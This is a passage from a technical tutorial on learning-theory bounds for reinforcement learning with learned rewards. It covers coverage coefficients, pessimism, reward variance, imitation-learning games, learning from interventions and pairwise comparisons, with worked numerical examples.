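A coefficient of 5 means that the policy does nothing more than five times as often as the data does. If the policy does something that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite. The policy's valuation error is now at most

[ 1/(1 − γ) ] · Σ d_π(s, a) · | e(s, a) | ≤ [ C(π)/(1 − γ) ] · Σ μ(s, a) · | e(s, a) | = C(π) · ε_μ / (1 − γ)

The inequality replaces each d_π(s, a) by the larger number C(π) · μ(s, a). Applying it to both policies gives

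gap(π̂) ≤ [ C(π*) + C(π̂) ] · ε_μ / (1 − γ) + ε_opt

In the example, π* always gives A, which makes up half of the data, so its coefficient is 1/0.5 = 2. The policy trained on the first learned reward always gives C, which makes up 1% of the data, so its coefficient is 100. The average error is 0.065, so the bound is (2 + 100) × 0.065 = 6.63.

That is useless in a task where no policy can lose more than 1. The bound is loose because it allows for all of the error to be on C, when most of it is on A. Squared errors give a tighter bound here because they give more weight to a single large mistake. In a one-step task, a policy's valuation error is at most the square root of the product of its coverage coefficient and the mean squared error on the data. The mean squared error is 0.0275, which gives 0.23 for π* and 1.66 for π̂, a total of 1.89. The true valuation errors are 0.1 and 1.5.

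### How much coverage a guarantee needs

Theorems differ in which policies they require the data to cover. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where one finite coefficient has to hold for every policy, from single-policy coverage, where it has to hold for just one, such as π*. All-policy coverage is hard to achieve. In Go, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to contain almost every position. Data spread evenly over all positions would qualify, but the coefficient would then grow with the number of positions.

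The coverage coefficient can also be very large for text. Suppose the feedback data consists of responses from π_ref, and π_ref gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half. The whole response then has a probability of 2^−100, and a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of about 10^30. This surely overstates the danger, because a reward model trained on similar responses may score this one accurately. Che also describes *feature coverage*, which requires only that the data vary in every direction of a feature space. If the reward is a linear function of the features, such data can determine the reward without containing every response.

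For language models, Song and colleagues use a compromise, a local condition that covers only policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. This is enough for RLHF if the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, because the policy that maximises it with penalty weight β then has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2R′/β. In the three-response example, a penalty with β = 0.5 limits C to 3.6% of responses and reduces the trained policy's coefficient from 100 to 3.6, but with β = 0.1 the coefficient is still 86. Song and colleagues warn that even when the KL divergence is modest on average, the ratio for individual responses can be exponentially large.

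### Why the trained policy is harder to cover than the best one

The coefficient for π̂ is the main difficulty in the bound because π̂ depends on R̂, while the best policy is fixed by the task. Training selects π̂ because it scores highly under R̂, so it tends to find behavior whose reward R̂ overestimates.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study this effect when the dataset contains actual rewards but the learner can't collect more data. Their decomposition has the same three parts. They call the overvaluation of the trained policy *spurious correlation*, because the policy and the errors depend on the same data. They call the part for the best policy *intrinsic uncertainty*.

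The simplest case is a single choice among several actions. The learner estimates each action's reward by averaging the noisy rewards in the data. Suppose one action has a true reward of 1 and appears 10,000 times, while 100 other actions have a true reward of 0 and appear once each, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, so the expected error is zero for any action chosen before seeing the data. But the highest of the 100 estimates based on one sample will be about 2.5 on average, so a policy that picks the highest estimate will almost always pick an action with a true reward of 0.

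The learner needs either more data on the worthless actions or a way to account for the uncertainty in their estimates. More data on the good action would not help, because its estimate is already accurate. Jin and colleagues subtract from each estimate an allowance for its uncertainty, a method known as *pessimism*. With an allowance of four standard errors, the good action's estimate falls only to about 0.96, while the best-looking worthless one falls to about −1.5.

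If the allowances are large enough, no estimate exceeds the true value, so the trained policy cannot be overvalued. The gap is then at most twice the total allowance that π* accumulates, so only the data's coverage of π* matters. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can remove this remaining loss entirely. A learner cannot reliably find the best policy if the data contains little information about what that policy does.

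### When training stops short

So far the optimisation error has been a number to add at the end. For language models it can be the largest part of the loss. Developers train them by *policy gradient* methods, which sample responses and make the better-scoring ones more likely in small steps. In the simplest model of this process, each response y has an adjustable score θ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Without a KL penalty, the scores change at the rate

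dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · [ R̂(y) − J_R̂(π) ]

A response gains probability if its learned reward is above the policy's current average. If all likely responses have nearly the same learned reward, every response either has a learned reward close to that average or has a tiny π(y), so the policy hardly changes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this by the *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The limit is proportional to the starting variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit 10 times higher. The theorem covers ordinary language models and applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and cannot grow quickly.

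Ranking accuracy does not prevent this, because it ignores how far apart the rewards are. A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training on a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. Training can be fast on a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if that model gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others and the starting policy gives that response reasonably often. The theorem assumes the simple model with a separate score for each response.

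The three-part equation measures the optimisation term in units of the learned reward. Suppose R̂ = R/1000 in the three-response example and training leaves the policy at the data's frequencies. The true return is 0.892 and the gap is 0.108, all of it due to failed training. But the optimisation term is about 0.0001, and the valuation errors of 0.999 and −0.891 make up the rest of the gap. Multiplying R̂ by 1,000 removes both valuation errors and raises the optimisation term to 0.108. A small optimisation term is therefore weak evidence that training succeeded unless the two rewards are on comparable scales.

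The experiments used the language model Pythia-2.8B, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. On the policy's own responses, the sixth was 100% accurate and had a reward variance of 0.11, while one of the others was 66% accurate and had a variance of 0.63. Training on the sixth raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26.

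After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on existing response pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy also became more important with longer training, when the true reward levelled off and could fall for policies trained on the learned reward models.

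High variance does not make up for inaccuracy either. Among four publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest increase in learned reward. The true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

The slowness also depends on the method. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses from an existing policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. This choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in this setting.

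### Errors that speed up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an error in the reward can help when training on an accurate reward would stall. For example, suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and bad ones −1, and the starting policy gives the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20%, and bad ones 79%. The average reward is then −0.62. By the formula above, the best response's score grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. Training on the true reward can therefore move most of the probability to the mediocre response and leave it there for a long time, because the gradient almost vanishes when one response dominates.

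Now suppose R̂ equals R except that it gives the mediocre response −1. This is an error of 1.8, so the uniform bound allows a gap of up to 3.6. But the best response still has the highest reward, and the policy moves straight to it. In the decomposition, training on R has no valuation errors but leaves an optimisation term of about 0.2 while the policy is stuck. Training on R̂ removes that loss, and the error in R̂ adds none because neither π* nor the final policy gives the mediocre response.

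If p is the starting probability of the best response, the theorem shows that the time to reach it is at least of order p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most of order 1/p with the altered one. The difference grows without limit as p shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows much more slowly. Apart from constants, it is only 10 when p is 10^−13. The theorem also assumes that raising one response's score does not change the others. If the best and the mediocre response are similar enough that training on one raises the other's score, the mediocre response need not delay reaching the best one.

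Shang and colleagues also describe errors that hardly matter. Giving a response too low a reward is usually harmless if the response isn't among the best, because training moves away from anything below the current average. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never gives also have little effect if training time is limited, though the probability that counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially as that time grows. This is consistent with the coverage bound, where a rare, overrated response caused all the loss, because that bound allows for a policy that maximises R̂ completely.

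To test whether these distinctions help in choosing a reward model, Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy score. Their version does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response has a learned reward below the policy's average. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The adjusted score usually predicted the increase in true reward better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

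In a second experiment, on partial credit, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. One instruction, for example, was to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. But in some of these cases, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

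## Bounds when the reward is learned from demonstrations or interventions

Demonstrations show what an expert did but contain no rewards, so we cannot measure how far a reward function learned from them is from R. Bounds that depend on this error are therefore hard to apply. Imitation learning avoids the problem by limiting how much return the policy can lose under any reward function that R could plausibly be.

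### The bound over a reward class

Let F be a class of reward functions that contains R. For driving, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* suggests that F might include functions that reward staying near the centre of the lane and obeying the speed limit. Whichever of them is the true one, the gap to the expert is at most the largest gap under any function in F:

J_R(π_E) − J_R(π) ≤ max over f in F of [ J_f(π_E) − J_f(π) ]

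The right-hand side does not contain R. A learner can estimate J_f(π_E) from the demonstrations and J_f(π) by running its own policy, so it can shrink the bound without knowing the true reward.

The bound can be much larger than the true gap because it allows for the worst function in F. Suppose the expert always gives response A, worth 1, and the learner gives A 90% of the time and B, worth 0.8, the rest of the time. The true gap is 0.02. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.2, because one of those functions gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, but the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold if the class leaves out R.

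Minimising the bound can be described as a game with two players:

min over π, max over f in F, of [ J_f(π_E) − J_f(π) ]

The policy player chooses π, and the reward player chooses the function f under which the expert beats π by the most. In practice, one program plays both sides, repeatedly adjusting f to score the expert's behaviour above the policy's and then training the policy on f. The current f is the learned reward R̂. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, the value of the game is zero, because copying the expert exactly makes the difference zero for every f. R̂ may therefore differ greatly from R when training ends, even if the gap has closed.

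### What an approximate solution guarantees

Real training never solves the game exactly. Swamy and colleagues work out how much return an approximate solution can lose over an episode of T steps. Let U(π, f) be the expert's average lead per step:

U(π, f) = [ J_f(π_E) − J_f(π) ] / T

Suppose training ends with a policy π̂ and a reward function f̂ such that neither player could improve its position by more than ε/2 by changing its choice. Then, for every f in F,

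U(π̂, f) ≤ U(π̂, f̂) + ε/2 ≤ U(π_E, f̂) + ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The first inequality holds because the reward player could gain at most ε/2 by switching from f̂ to f. The second holds because the policy player could gain at most ε/2 by switching to the expert's policy. The last step uses U(π_E, f̂) = 0, since the expert has no lead over itself. R is in F, so U(π̂, R) is also at most ε, and multiplying by T gives

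J_R(π_E) − J_R(π̂) ≤ εT

Swamy and colleagues get 2εT because they halve the functions to keep the payoffs between −1 and 1.

This method, *reward matching*, has to run the learner's policy in the real environment or an accurate simulator. The alternative is to match *action values*. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. A result called the performance difference lemma turns the gap into a sum of one-step comparisons:

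J_R(π_E) − J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ ( Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − average of Q^π(sₜ, a) over actions a from π ) ]

Here the states sₜ and actions aₜ come from the expert. Each term is the loss from letting the learner take over one step earlier. Recorded demonstrations are enough to compare the actions, so the learner never has to act during training. But Q^π can be as large as T, so a mismatch at a single step can lose a whole episode's reward, and the bound grows with T². *Behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded actions, belongs to this group.

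The lemma also works in the other direction, with states from the learner and action values from the expert. Each term is then the loss from one learner action if the expert takes over afterwards. This requires an expert who can say what they would do in any state the learner reaches. DAgger (2011) collects such answers. Let H bound how far the value of any action can differ from the average value of the expert's actions in the same state. H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake.

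| What the learner matches | What it needs | Gap is at most of order | Gap can reach order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on its own behaviour | Running its policy | εT | εT |
| Action values, on the expert's states | Recorded demonstrations only | εT² | εT² |
| Action values, on its own states | Running its policy and querying the expert | εHT | εT |

Each bound applies to any algorithm that solves the corresponding game to within ε, however it searches for a policy. All the bounds assume that F contains the relevant functions and that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

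### Why one early mistake can cost the whole episode

The last column of the table is based on an example called CLIFF. A learner walks along the edge of a cliff in an episode of T steps. One action continues along the edge, and another drops the learner to the bottom, where it stays until the episode ends. The reward is −1 for the action that causes the fall and for every step at the bottom, and 0 otherwise. The expert never falls. Suppose the learner falls with probability p at the first step and makes no other mistakes. If it falls, it receives −1 at each of the T steps, so the gap is pT.

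Reward matching runs the learner's policy and counts every step at the bottom, so the average loss per step is p. With T = 100 and a training error of ε = 0.001, p is at most 0.001 and the gap is at most 0.1.

Matching action values on recorded data compares actions only in states that the expert visited. The mismatch is p at the first step and zero at the other 99, so the average is p/100. The learner can therefore fall with probability 0.1 and still have a training error of 0.001, but the gap is 10. In general, a training error of ε over T steps allows p to be as large as εT, and the gap is then εT².

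Being able to query the expert doesn't help, because the expert could not climb back up either. H is then as large as T, and the bound is again of order εT². In another example, LOOP, the learner can enter a state that never appears in the demonstrations, but the expert would need only one step to return. H is therefore 1, and the bound grows linearly in T.

Reward matching has a linear bound, but keeping ε small can be hard. If the learner has a 0.001 chance of slipping at every step along the cliff, it loses about 4.9 on average over 100 steps, or 0.049 per step. To reach ε = 0.001, it could slip only about once in 50,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, a learner with a constant error rate κ in choosing actions can lose return of order κT², whatever feedback it receives.

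Reward matching can also be much harder to compute than action-value matching. If each of 20 steps offers two actions and every action leads to a new state, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible episodes to search. Matching action values on a fixed set of states requires only 20 choices between two actions.

The quadratic loss is a worst case. In the simulated robot tasks that Swamy and colleagues tested, behavioural cloning recovered the best policy once it had enough data. Their reward-matching method, AdRIL, needed far less data on HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot.

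### Finite demonstrations and finite training

So far ε has combined the error from too few demonstrations with the error from too little training. To separate them, let Ĵ_f be the average return of the n demonstrations under f. The *estimation error* Δ_n is the largest difference between Ĵ_f and J_f(π_E) over all f in F.

Suppose training lasts K rounds, with reward function f_k and policy π_k in round k. The final policy π̄ picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode, so its return is their average. The *regret* of the reward player, Reg_f, is how much larger the demonstrations' total lead over the K policies would have been under the best single function in F than under the functions actually used. The policy player's regret, Reg_π, is how much more total learned reward the best single policy would have earned. The gap then splits as follows:

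J_R(π_E) − J_R(π̄)

≤ Δ_n + (1/K) Σ [ Ĵ_R − J_R(π_k) ]

≤ Δ_n + Reg_f/K + (1/K) Σ [ Ĵ_f_k − J_f_k(π_k) ]

≤ 2Δ_n + Reg_f/K + (1/K) Σ [ J_f_k(π_E) − J_f_k(π_k) ]

≤ 2Δ_n + (Reg_f + Reg_π)/K

The first and third steps replace the demonstrations with the expert's true average, which adds Δ_n to the bound each time. The second step replaces the unknown R with the functions used in training, which adds the reward player's regret. The last step holds because the expert's policy can't do better than the best single policy.

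More demonstrations reduce only Δ_n, and more rounds reduce only the regret terms. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that ordinary gradient steps keep the reward player's regret to order √K when rewards are linear in a list of features. Some known algorithms achieve the same order for the policy player in certain classes of tasks. When both regrets are of this order, the training part of the bound shrinks as 1/√K.

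The paper also bounds the estimation part for linear rewards. Let B limit the length of the weight vector, b the length of an episode's total feature vector, and v the variance of that vector across demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_n ≤ B · [ √( 2v · log(2/δ) / n ) + 4b · log(2/δ) / n ]

When B, b and v all equal 1 and δ = 0.05, the term 2Δ_n is 0.84 with 100 demonstrations and 0.057 with 10,000. The gap can't exceed 2 in this case, so 100 demonstrations give only a weak guarantee. Once n is large, halving the bound takes about four times as many demonstrations.

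### Faster rates

The main theorem of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a better rate, but for a different quantity. It applies to a version of the game in which the policy earns a bonus for randomness, with weight β. It assumes that rewards are linear in d features, that different weights lead to different behaviour, and that n exceeds a certain threshold. The squared error in the reward weights then falls as 1/n. The KL divergence between the expert's episodes and the learner's also falls as 1/n, except for any part that remains because no reward in the class reproduces the expert. If some reward in the class does reproduce the expert and the environment is deterministic, the divergence is of order d/n, and no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

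The paper's direct bound on the gap still falls only as 1/√n. The randomness bonus adds a loss proportional to β, so the total bound keeps this rate if β also shrinks as 1/√n.

A *second-order* bound, which depends on the variance of the expert's results, shows when the gap itself can fall faster. The paper quotes one that Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved in 2024. Let D be the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between the two distributions over episodes that never exceeds their KL divergence. Let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and M. Apart from constants and logarithms,

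gap ≤ √(V · D) + M · D

V is the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the average squared difference between the value of the expert's chosen action and the average value of the expert's actions in that state. If D falls as 1/n, the bound is of order √(V/n) + M/n. An expert who always takes the same action in the same state has V = 0, so the bound halves when the number of demonstrations n doubles. But if the randomness bonus correctly describes the expert, the expert sometimes takes worse actions, so V is positive unless all actions are equally good, and the slower √(V/n) term remains.

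These second-order bounds are informative only if the learner can closely reproduce the expert's episodes, whereas the bound over a reward class requires only that the returns match. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2025 result by Max Simchowitz and colleagues showing that the errors of methods trained without access to the environment, such as behavioural cloning, grow exponentially with T in the worst case. A method that knows the environment and matches returns avoids this growth if R is in F and the estimation error is small.

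### Experts that the learner cannot copy

Robots and people have different bodies and senses, so a learner often cannot reproduce what a human expert does. The value of the game is then above zero, and no amount of data or training can remove the remaining loss. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* presents three results for this situation, two of which are new.

The most general one concerns a finite class Π of policies that does not include the expert's, in an environment whose transitions the learner knows. A method called STILE chooses the policy in Π whose behaviour is closest to the demonstrations. With N expert samples and probability at least 1 − δ, its gap is at most

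[ 3/(1 − γ) ] · min over π in Π of ‖d_π − d_E‖₁, plus a term of order [ 1/(1 − γ) ] · √( (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here d_π and d_E are the visitation frequencies of π and of the expert, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The bound is linear in 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task. However, STILE compares every pair of policies, so a million policies require about 500 billion comparisons.

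The second result is a lower bound that the paper takes from Jia and colleagues. For some tasks with T steps and some classes of up to 2^T policies, any method that comes within 1/4 of the best return needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, whether it queries a simulator or an expert who reveals exact action values. Therefore, no method can be fast in general without further assumptions.

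The third result adds such an assumption. GUITAR, a faster method, starts training episodes from states in the demonstrations, which saves it from having to find them. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there, so practising from the expert's states can be a waste. The theorem measures this mismatch by the *policy completeness error*, ε_Π. On the expert's states, it compares the improvement from the best possible actions with the improvement from the best policy in Π, and takes the largest shortfall over all current policies in Π and all rewards in F. With unlimited expert data, rewards between 0 and 1, and K rounds, the gap is at most

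T · ε_Π + T² · ε_RL + T · √( ln|F| / K )

where ε_RL is the error of the reinforcement learning step. More rounds remove the last term and more careful training shrinks the middle one, but ε_Π is fixed by the task and the two classes. The paper suggests setting ε_RL to 1/T to make the middle term linear in T. That term is then T, which is already the largest gap possible, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller ε_RL. Similarly, ε_Π has to be well below 1.

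*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* also recommends starting some episodes from states that a less skilled but imitable policy visited. The benefit depends on how well those states cover the ones that the best policy available to the learner visits.

A different problem arises when the expert is *confounded*, meaning that it reacts to something that affects the reward but is missing from the data. In the doors example of Weihs and colleagues, the expert knows which of three doors hides a reward of 2. If the demonstrations record only which door the expert opened, an agent that picks a door at random matches them perfectly, so its payoff in the game is zero for every function of the door alone. Yet the expert earns 2 and the agent averages −2/3. The bound fails because R depends on where the reward is, so R is not in F.

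Adding the location to the records would allow F to include R again, but it might not change the agent's choice. Suppose F contains every function of door and location with values between −2 and 2. The expert's largest possible lead is then 2⅔ over a learner that guesses and 4 over one that always opens the coded door, which earns a safe 1. A learner that minimises the bound would therefore still guess. It would prefer the coded door only if F were narrow enough to exclude most rewards other than R.

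### Rewards from interventions

A person supervising a robot can often notice a mistake more easily than correct it. *RLIF* therefore ignores how good the correction is and trains the policy to avoid being interrupted. Its guarantee bounds the gap under the true reward, but only if people interrupt because the robot is acting badly under that reward.

In the model, the person follows their own policy π_exp when they take over, but judges the robot's actions by the action values of a reference policy π_ref, which may be much better than π_exp. They intervene with probability p if their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin m, and with probability 1 − p otherwise. The theorem requires p to be above 0.5, and the simulations used values near 0.95. The theorem also assumes that neither π_exp nor π_ref would itself exceed the margin.

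The proof uses a slightly stricter rule, under which the person compares the robot with π_ref using the action values of π_ref, and with π_exp using those of π_exp. A step without an intervention earns 1. Its expected reward is p if the robot's action is within the margin on both comparisons and 1 − p if it is not. The policy π̂ that maximises this reward therefore stays within the margin in every state. By the performance difference lemma, its shortfall relative to π_ref is

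J_R(π_ref) − J_R(π̂) = [ 1/(1 − γ) ] · E[ Q_ref(s, π_ref(s)) − Q_ref(s, π̂(s)) ] ≤ mε / (1 − γ)

where the average is over the states that π̂ visits. The difference is zero where the two policies choose the same action and at most m elsewhere. The same argument works for π_exp, and ε is the larger of the two shares of disagreement. Adding the shortfall of π_ref or π_exp relative to the best policy gives

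gap(π̂) ≤ min{ J_R(π*) − J_R(π_ref), J_R(π*) − J_R(π_exp) } + mε / (1 − γ)

Suppose γ = 0.99, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, so the last term is 2. If a person's own driving loses 30 relative to the best policy but the policy behind their judgement loses only 5, the gap is at most 7. For DAgger, which copies the person's actions, the corresponding bound is 32. *RLIF* concludes that its method is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. The bounds also allow either method to do much better than the person.

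Real people may not follow this rule. A driver who brakes just before a collision is reacting to several earlier mistakes as well as the latest action. Reinforcement learning can still assign the penalty to those earlier actions, but the theorem does not cover this case. A person who tolerates many poor actions has a large m, and one who intervenes at random provides no information about R.

Simulations support the emphasis on judgement. The table shows scores for a two-legged walking robot, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The robot's supervisor could score only about 20 on the task.

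| Method and interventions | Score |
|---|---|
| RLIF, judging by a policy that scores about 110 | 103 |
| RLIF, judging by a policy that scores about 60 | 67 |
| RLIF, judging by a policy that scores about 10 | 34 |
| RLIF, random interventions | 19 |
| DAgger | 12 |

The best result thus depends on a supervisor who can judge walking extremely well despite walking badly. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy trained with random interventions still scored 75 when the supervisor scored about 15, possibly because training started from 50 demonstrations by a skilled policy, in which every step was given the highest available reward.

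*RLIF* also tested the method with a human operator and a real robot arm. After six rounds and 20 minutes of training, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. The operator stepped in whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly, but the experiment did not measure how closely those decisions followed the rule in the theorem.

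## Bounds when the reward is learned from comparisons

A learner that sees only comparisons has no expert to match. But the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of every label under any candidate reward, so standard statistical methods can bound the error of R̂ itself, which in turn bounds the gap. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives such bounds for rewards that are linear in known features.

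### From labels to an error in the reward

Suppose each pair of a prompt x and a response y is described by a list of d numbers φ(x, y), called its features, and the true reward is R(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y) for some unknown weights w*. For a language model, the features can be the activations in the last layer before the output. The theory treats the features as fixed, although developers often keep training them along with the weights.

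A comparison of y₁ with y₀ depends only on the difference in their features, z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀):

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ( w*·z )

Maximum likelihood gives an estimate ŵ. The labels contain no information about a feature on which the compared responses always agree, so the error has to be measured on differences. Let ε_n be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on the n labelled pairs:

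ε_n = √( (1/n) Σ [ (ŵ − w*)·zᵢ ]² )

The shape of the loss L limits this error. For a pair whose rewards differ by u, the loss has curvature 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)). Let M be the largest difference in reward that the allowed weights permit, and let κ = 2 + e^M + e^(−M). Moving from w* to ŵ then lifts L at least ε_n²/(2κ) above its tangent at w*. At w* itself, the labels differ from their predicted probabilities only by chance, so the slope of L is pure noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, following this slope lowers L by at most C · ε_n · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ), where C is a constant. Since ŵ has the lowest loss, the lift cannot exceed the drop. Dividing by ε_n and absorbing the factor of 2 into C gives

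ε_n ≤ C · κ · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

If no feature vector is longer than L₀ and no weight vector longer than B, then M = 2L₀B. (The lemma in the paper prints half this exponent, but its proof gives 2L₀B.)

### Why near-certain preferences carry little information

The factor κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is about 5 for M = 1, 22 for M = 3, 150 for M = 5 and 22,000 for M = 10.

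Suppose people compare the same two responses 1,000 times. If the rewards are equal, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.06. If they differ by 5, the worse response wins about 7 times, and the standard error is 0.39. If they differ by 8, there is a 72% chance that the worse response never wins. If it never wins, the maximum likelihood estimate of the difference is whatever upper limit the developer has set.

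This does no harm if the policy only has to avoid the bad response. It matters when the policy must choose between two good responses that labellers have only compared with a bad one. Suppose the good responses are better than the bad one by 5 and by 6. After 1,000 comparisons of each with the bad one, the estimated difference between the good responses has a standard error of 0.75, almost as large as the true difference of 1. Comparing them directly 1,000 times would reduce the standard error to 0.07.

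For a single pair, the standard error grows only as √κ. The bound has a factor of κ because its proof combines the low curvature of the most lopsided pair with the high noise of an evenly matched pair, even though no pair has both.

### From the reward error to the gap

Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, so that J_R(π) = w*·φ̄(π). Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the fitted reward, and let v = φ̄(π*) − φ̄(π̂). Then

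gap(π̂) = w*·v ≤ (w* − ŵ)·v ≤ ε_n · √( v·S⁻¹v ), where S = (1/n) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ

The first inequality holds because π̂ scores at least as high as π* under ŵ, so ŵ·v is at most zero. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The square root is a coverage coefficient for linear rewards, and it is large if π* and π̂ differ in a way that the labelled pairs rarely do. For example, suppose the two policies differ by one unit of a single feature. If only one labelled pair in 100 differs in that feature, also by one unit, the coefficient is 10.

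The bound shrinks as 1/√n if the coefficient stays fixed. But π̂ depends on the labels, so the coefficient can grow as fast as the error falls.

### A policy that fails at every sample size

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with only four responses. Their example is abstract, but we can think of its two relevant features as an invented citation, worth −1, and a friendly tone, worth 0.1.

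| Response | Invented citation | Friendly tone | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Labellers compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and responses 2 and 3 in the remaining one. The comparisons of responses 1 and 2 show how much a friendly tone is worth, but only one label gives information about invented citations. The labeller prefers response 2 in that comparison with probability 27%. If so, the fitted weight for invented citations is almost always positive, and the policy picks response 1 or 2, losing at least 1 compared with response 4.

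More data of the same kind never corrects the mistake, so the expected gap stays above 0.25 however large n becomes, which is above the 0.1 stated in the theorem. In the bound, the error ε_n falls as 1/√n, but the coverage coefficient for invented citations is √n, so their product stays constant.

### Pessimism

The failed policy treats one lucky label as if it were as reliable as thousands. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues avoids this in four steps:

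1. Fit ŵ by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect all the weights w whose reward differences on the labelled pairs are within f of those of ŵ, in root-mean-square terms. Here f is the bound on ε_n, so the set contains w* with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For each policy, compute the lowest return that any w in the set gives it, relative to a fixed reference.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

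With φ_ref as the reference's feature vector, step 3 has an exact solution if we ignore the limit on the length of w:

lowest return of π = ŵ·(φ̄(π) − φ_ref) − f · √( (φ̄(π) − φ_ref)·S⁻¹(φ̄(π) − φ_ref) )

The penalty on a policy is thus proportional to how poorly the data covers its difference from the reference. If response 3 is the reference in the example, the set includes a negative weight for invented citations even after the misleading label, because the true weight of −1 had a 27% chance of producing that label. Responses 1 and 2 therefore have low worst-case values. Response 4 differs from the reference only in tone, which nearly all the comparisons cover. With a margin of two standard errors, the learner typically needs about 1,600 comparisons to be confident that a friendly tone has a positive value. With fewer comparisons, it may choose response 3, which loses only 0.1.

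The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels out of every comparison, so its weight is unknown and either response's reward could be almost anything, but the difference between the two rewards is easy to learn. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

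As with the allowances of Jin and colleagues, the pessimistic return never exceeds the true one, here because the set contains w*. Only the undervaluation of π* can therefore add to the gap:

gap(π̂) ≤ 2f · √( (φ̄(π*) − φ_ref)·S⁻¹(φ̄(π*) − φ_ref) )

The bound no longer depends on how well the data covers the trained policy. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*, so a learner can compete with every policy that the data covers well, without knowing in advance which policies those are. If some direction is missing from the data, S has no inverse, so Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S.

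They also prove that if the coverage coefficient of π* can be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a gap of smaller order than Λ√(d/n). Pessimism therefore achieves the best possible rate in n, d and Λ. However, the proof uses hard cases with small rewards, so it doesn't establish whether the exponential factor κ is unavoidable.

Labellers sometimes rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four became six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound for this procedure, but fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of a large dataset.

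### Reward models that are not linear

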